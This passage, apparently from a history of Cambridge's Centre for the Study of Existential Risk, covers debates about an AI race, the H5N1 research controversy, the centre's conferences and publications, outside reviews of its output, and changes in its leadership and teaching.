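Brundage, Avin and their colleagues left out harm that nobody intends, such as competitors neglecting safety to get ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, who was CFI's executive director, took up this problem in a short conceptual paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They had noticed that people were increasingly describing AI as a race for strategic advantage, sometimes a military one. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

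Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the story of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and may bring countries closer to conflict. The story could do damage even if it was false, because a government that believes its rival is racing may start to race too, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same. They therefore thought that AI researchers should describe their work carefully, and looked for ways to present AI as something that countries could develop together.

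Ethics guidelines were multiplying by then, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of them, drew on this argument and agreed that race talk makes precautions and cooperation less likely. But it also said that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself". If so, better language would not be enough, because a company that is really about to lose its lead will not slow down just because people stop calling the competition a race.

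The paper jointly won the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The sponsor was the Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI companies (CSER, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). CFI belonged to the Partnership, and Price co-edited the proceedings in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published the paper. The award was a success with the audience CSER wanted to reach, but it came from people who already had ties to the two writers.

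### Less time than he expected

All this work was based on the assumption that human-level AI was still decades away. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most experts and surveys put it at least that far off, and added that "we need that time". About two years later he told Sergay that, among the experts he had spoken to, "hardly anyone says less than 20 years" for true general AI. Some said 300 to 500 years, or never, and surveys suggested that it might well come around the middle of the century.

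These were other people's opinions, and he reported them fairly. By late 2026, less than ten years later, AI systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' research. People still disagree about what counts as general AI, but few would now consider 20 years a short forecast.

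### AI: Futures and Responsibility

Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to direct AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CFI and CSER. Its researchers study how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, look for measures that would help across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put them into practice.

One of the centre's projects is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI strategy. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, described what they had learned from running it over several years. They had become much more worried about war. Even when players made strong efforts on AI safety, the game often ended badly because a country that was falling behind started a conflict to stop its rival from gaining permanent dominance. The game shows how its players think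 governments would behave, which is weaker evidence than how governments do behave, but it does suggest that safety work alone would not remove the dangers of an AI race.

In 2025 and 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject of his paper with Cave. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They thought that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the government's AI plans were mainly about using the technology throughout the economy. In their view, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using the fear of China to argue against regulation.

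He then wrote a paper with three co-authors on where the story came from, and one of the co-authors summarised the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). In 2017, the year Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their warning, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy.

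The story also came from outside the companies. According to the same article, the American policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips came partly from people who feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. One of the officials involved, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at FHI. So some of the thinking behind the race came from the field that Ó hÉigeartaigh had spent years helping to build.

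His tone towards AI developers had also changed. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who both attended the Puerto Rico conference, helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015. Ten years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh was publicly criticising the company's argument for beating China.

The evidence about China is good but not conclusive. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring ways to develop it. But the companies have far less money than their American rivals, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a large state project would require. A secret programme could still exist, and Chinese policy could change, perhaps in response to American talk of a race.

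*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, citing his paper with the three co-authors, *When the Chips Are Down*. It adds that officials might race anyway, because if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable, they may tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of the technology. In his airline comparison, Ó hÉigeartaigh had considered a 1 per cent risk too high.

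## What did the conferences and early research produce, and how were they judged?

### Germany and the bird flu debate

CSER held meetings well before it had any postdocs, and several early ones were about biology. According to Hebden, a scientific attaché to the German government approached the centre in October 2013, two months after Ó hÉigeartaigh became its acting manager. CSER and the Germans held a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014. Two workshops followed, one on managing risk in biotechnology and one on research into how flu spreads, which Volkswagen hosted that December. Price noticed that the centre's European contacts seemed most interested in biological risks.

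In early 2015, CSER opened a monthly seminar series with a debate on flu research. Scientists in the Netherlands and the United States had added mutations to the bird flu virus H5N1 until it could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal substitute for humans in studying flu. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought such work was too dangerous. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written the original H5N1 study, defended it.

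The virus was unlikely to escape from a laboratory, but any pandemic that followed could kill more than a billion people. Lipsitch multiplied the chance of such an accident by the number of deaths, and calculated that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. (A two-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths gives that figure.) He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000, which at the low end would still mean two expected deaths per laboratory per year.

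Smith replied that the world needed the research because it would show which mutations mattered and how well vaccines worked. That would help governments decide whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic, for instance by stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry in China. The disagreement depends on whether governments would act differently because of these experiments, and whether safer ones could teach them the same things. Hebden gives no estimate from Smith of how many lives the research might save, so there was no figure to compare with Lipsitch's.

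### Clare College, December 2016

Once it had a research team, CSER held a larger event, the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. PreventionWeb's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016* gives its subtitle as "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?" The Templeton grant for CSER's core project supported the conference, and FLI cosponsored it.

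Each day had its own subject: machine intelligence, the "depreciation of earth systems" (biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks), and bioengineering. For each, the organisers wanted to cover what people knew about the risks, what could be learned from earlier attempts to deal with them, and where to go next.

CRASSH announced the conference as a gathering of what Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem", a community that had grown fast over five years. A fuller outline from Cambridge Global Food Security describes several separate communities, including technologists, security researchers and governance specialists, who "still have much to learn from one another". The second description fits the speakers better, because most of them had made their careers outside existential risk. CSER lists a few people from AI, such as Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and Victoria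 Krakovna of FLI, alongside the climate physicist Tim Palmer, an executive from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, and the head of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences' secretariat.

CSER also invited graduate students and early and mid-career researchers to submit abstracts of at least 500 words for sessions on the second day. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Matthijs Maas's talk on nuclear security and governance was among the best received of these. Maas was a research associate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American group.

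### The special issue of *Futures*

The conference led to a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*, edited by Currie. CSER counted fifteen papers, apparently including the introduction, and said that many began as conference talks. For example, Claire Craig of the Royal Society and Jo Husbands of the American National Academies both published papers on the subjects of their keynote lectures.

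In their introduction, *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that researchers had usually studied sudden "knock out" events, such as an asteroid strike, a pandemic or the development of superintelligent AI. Several contributors thought this missed slower routes to disaster. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Maas described "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation fails gradually through many connected weaknesses. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza were most worried about ecosystem collapse, because scientists know so little about how several stresses can combine to cause it.

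Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh supported this with evidence from past mass extinctions. That evidence suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience by the time an asteroid or volcano destroyed them. They concluded that researchers should study how stable the world's systems are as well as the hazards that might hit them, including smaller ones.

A paper in the issue by CSER staff took this approach. Avin, Wintle, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues classified catastrophes by the critical systems they would disrupt and the ways the damage would spread. A volcanic eruption and a nuclear war, for example, might both do most of their harm by ruining harvests, so one precaution could help against both. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called it one of the centre's most useful papers.

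Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that so broad an approach might make it hard to set strict limits on the field, and suggested treating existential risk partly as a way of looking at any new technology or institution. John Halstead did this for geoengineering with reflective particles. He asked whether research on it would raise or lower existential risk, and found it unclear how to weigh the plausible arguments on each side.

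Another group of contributors, working on the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, complained that speculation about general AI was "somewhat premature" and drew attention away from the specialised AI already in use. The prediction behind that complaint has held up poorly, but the worry about attention is harder to dismiss. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that considering different types of risk "needn't be a zero-sum game", and that dealing with technologies early might help people avoid later dangers. That may be true of a whole field, but a centre with eight researchers has to choose which risks to study.

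One paper, by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, had a quick practical result. It recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers from different parties, and the three launched one in January 2018. Jones was a Cambridge doctoral student whom Weitzdörfer had mentored, and CSER provided the group's secretariat. CSER reported that by early 2020 the group had advised on the drafting of a Future Generations Bill and started an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. Such groups cannot make law, so the group's work is better evidence of access to Parliament than of any change in policy.

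### The later conferences

CSER made the conference a biennial event. In 2018 the speakers took up recommendations from the first meeting and discussed problems that had since arisen in the research. The next conference, "2020 Hindsight", was planned for 6 and 7 April 2020 and was to look back at the field since Rees's *Our Final Century*, but CSER postponed it because of Covid-19. It evidently went ahead later in some form, since the centre has published videos and a list of speakers.

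The 2022 conference covered future risks, the lessons of real catastrophes, and effective global responses. CSER's researchers also presented the results of their second Templeton project. The speakers included people with experience of actual disasters, from the UN's disaster risk office and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, TB and Malaria. CSER's *Events* page lists another conference in 2024.

### Twenty issues in biological engineering

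Wintle had come to CSER to lead its horizon-scanning, and her first large study there shows how the method works. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, wanted to find developments that could affect the whole world but were still little known outside the field. They used a procedure that Sutherland had developed with colleagues:

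1. Each of 27 participants from universities, industry, security and policy submitted two to five issues. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 70.
2. The participants scored every issue from 1 to 1,000, without knowing who had suggested it. They considered how plausible and how new it was, and how much it might affect society over roughly 20 years.
3. The organisers cut the list to 34, and gave participants a chance to rescue issues that were about to go.
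4. Two or three people looked into each remaining issue. They were generally not experts in it and had not proposed it.
5. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the participants discussed all 34 and scored them again in private. The top 20 went into the paper, after a few final mergers and swaps.

Some people give high marks to everything, so the organisers standardised each person's scores before combining them. They subtracted the person's average from each score and divided the result by the person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores were spread. Someone who averaged 600, with a standard deviation of 100, would add 2 to an issue by giving it 800. A harsher marker who averaged 300, with the same standard deviation, would add the same amount by giving it 500.

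One of the 20 issues was new ways of controlling gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population much faster than ordinary inheritance would. One such method, the "daisy drive", splits the necessary genes into parts that eventually stop being inherited together, so the spread stops by itself. Another issue was military funding of synthetic biology, almost 60 per cent of which in the United States came from the defence research agency DARPA in 2014.

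Wintle and her colleagues acknowledged that the ranking was subjective, that some of the developments might never happen, and that all the participants were based in Britain or the United States. CSER recruited more widely when it repeated the exercise. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* drew on 38 participants from 13 countries.

Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the first scan very successful, though he noted that only some of the 20 issues were specifically about risk. CSER presented it at a 2017 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention and, in 2018, to scientific advisers at the international chemical weapons organisation. He said that participants at the 2017 meeting had found such exercises very useful because the convention had too little money and support to keep up with the science. Their interest does not show that the scan picked the right issues, which someone could only establish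 by checking which of the 20 turned out to matter.

### What Larks thought

The donor Larks produced the most sustained outside assessment of CSER, in yearly reviews of AI safety organisations. Larks read the organisations' papers and compared this output with their budgets, mostly leaving out public outreach and policy work because it is hard to know who deserves the credit.

In 2016 Larks criticised CSER for having put no research online in several years. Larks was a little kinder in the 2017 review, because the centre now had a page listing some of its work. Larks thought the foundations of decision theory were a valuable subject, but was not persuaded by Liu and Price's argument that people who are still deciding what to do have no definite degree of belief about what they will do. Larks objected that if such a person were forced to bet on their own choice, some odds would surely determine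 which side they took. Larks gave CSER little credit for its workshops, arguing that good ones should lead to papers.

That year Larks donated mainly to GCRI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave much less to another group, and gave nothing to CSER. GCRI had spent about $117,000 in 2017 and had produced a lot for the money. CSER's budget was several times larger, although Larks estimated that slightly less than half of it went to AI.

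In December 2018 Larks found that CSER had published more than in previous years, and conceded that timing might have explained the earlier gap. Larks now complained that its researchers chose "somewhat eclectic" topics, which might make them less effective. For example, Avin had written about awarding research grants by lottery, and Larks thought that reforming all of science funding was a very indirect way to reduce existential risk. Larks thought the *Futures* issue was mainly about developing the field, with less on the risks themselves, but found it plausible that many of the papers would not have existed without CSER.

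Larks was one reader, with openly stated preferences. The reviews were about AI, and Larks doubted that politicians could do much to make AI safer, so Larks was bound to give little credit to much of CSER's work. But Larks disclosed having friends at CSER and none at GCRI, so personal loyalty does not explain the verdict.

### His reply

Ó hÉigeartaigh answered both reviews in the comments. In 2017 he pointed out that CSER's first researcher had started in autumn 2015, so the centre had been doing research for one year, not several, when Larks first criticised it. Before the researcher arrived, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the centre's only employee, and he worked part-time. He also urged readers to donate to GCRI, even though Larks had just preferred it to CSER.

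In 2018 he added that most postdocs had started in mid-2016. They finished their first papers during 2017, and most then had to wait for peer review, so 2018 was a better guide to what CSER could produce. He also mentioned the time he and other leaders had spent setting up CFI, and listed 14 publications from the period that the review had not covered.

His point about timing is convincing, and the hiring dates support it. But he labelled only two of the 14 on his list as about AI. Four were about biodiversity or farming, including one on waterbirds, and another compared how China and Japan protect disaster victims. On nine of them, by his own grouping, CSER's researchers were co-authors on other people's projects. He had a good answer to the charge that CSER produced too little, but his list gave Larks more reason to call its topics eclectic. That range is less of a problem for anyone who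 accepts the argument of the *Futures* introduction, because if civilisation might collapse slowly through its ecosystems and institutions, ecologists and lawyers belong on CSER's staff.

He expected CSER to publish even more in 2019. In its February 2020 report, the centre listed six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports among its highlights from the previous four months. In one of the papers, CSER's researchers reviewed how people estimate the likelihood of existential catastrophes. They concluded that the field often relied on badly made estimates even when better ones existed, which is a more serious criticism than any Larks made of CSER.

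### Handing over, and coming back

Ó hÉigeartaigh still signed himself executive director in December 2018. By the time CSER announced its new funding, between September 2019 and February 2020, Rhodes was executive director and Ó hÉigeartaigh was co-director. So he gave up the title at some point in the intervening year or so, after holding it for four or five years.

He later returned to run the centre as interim director. CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a Columbia University historian who had written on population control and American state secrecy, would take over as director in July 2023, and that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay on to concentrate on AI governance and safety. CSER also quoted Rees's hope that Connelly would be "a major stimulus" to its work.

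By November 2024, Columbia had offered Connelly a post as vice dean for AI, and CSER was looking to replace him after only a short stay. The Future of Life Institute had helped to pay for a five-year director's post, but CSER advertised the job, as *Director (Fixed term)*, for one year initially, from January 2025. The centre hoped to make a case for a permanent post if its new master's degree did well. One of the director's duties was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

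### Teaching, and the closure at Oxford

On 16 April 2024 the University of Oxford closed FHI, the institute that had lent CSER its first manager, giving CSER a recent example of what could go wrong. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. This is only FHI's account, and it does not explain what the faculty objected to. But FHI was older and better known than CSER, and had received a very large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, so outside money and a reputation were evidently not enough to keep a centre open.

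CSER's master's degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, gives Cambridge another reason to keep the centre. In 2024 CSER advertised for two assistant professors to lead what it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, and it planned to take the first students in October 2025. According to the University of Cambridge, students learn how researchers study global risks, how policymakers might reduce them, and "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in the field. Applications for entry in October 2027 opened in September 2026. Students can also take a Cambridge doctorate in the subject at CSER.

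The centre is now part of a larger body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. In *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, a University of Cambridge advertisement for a post starting by September 2026, the institute called the MPhil "popular" and said that several recent appointments had strengthened CSER. The post was for a fixed term, like the two teaching posts of 2024.
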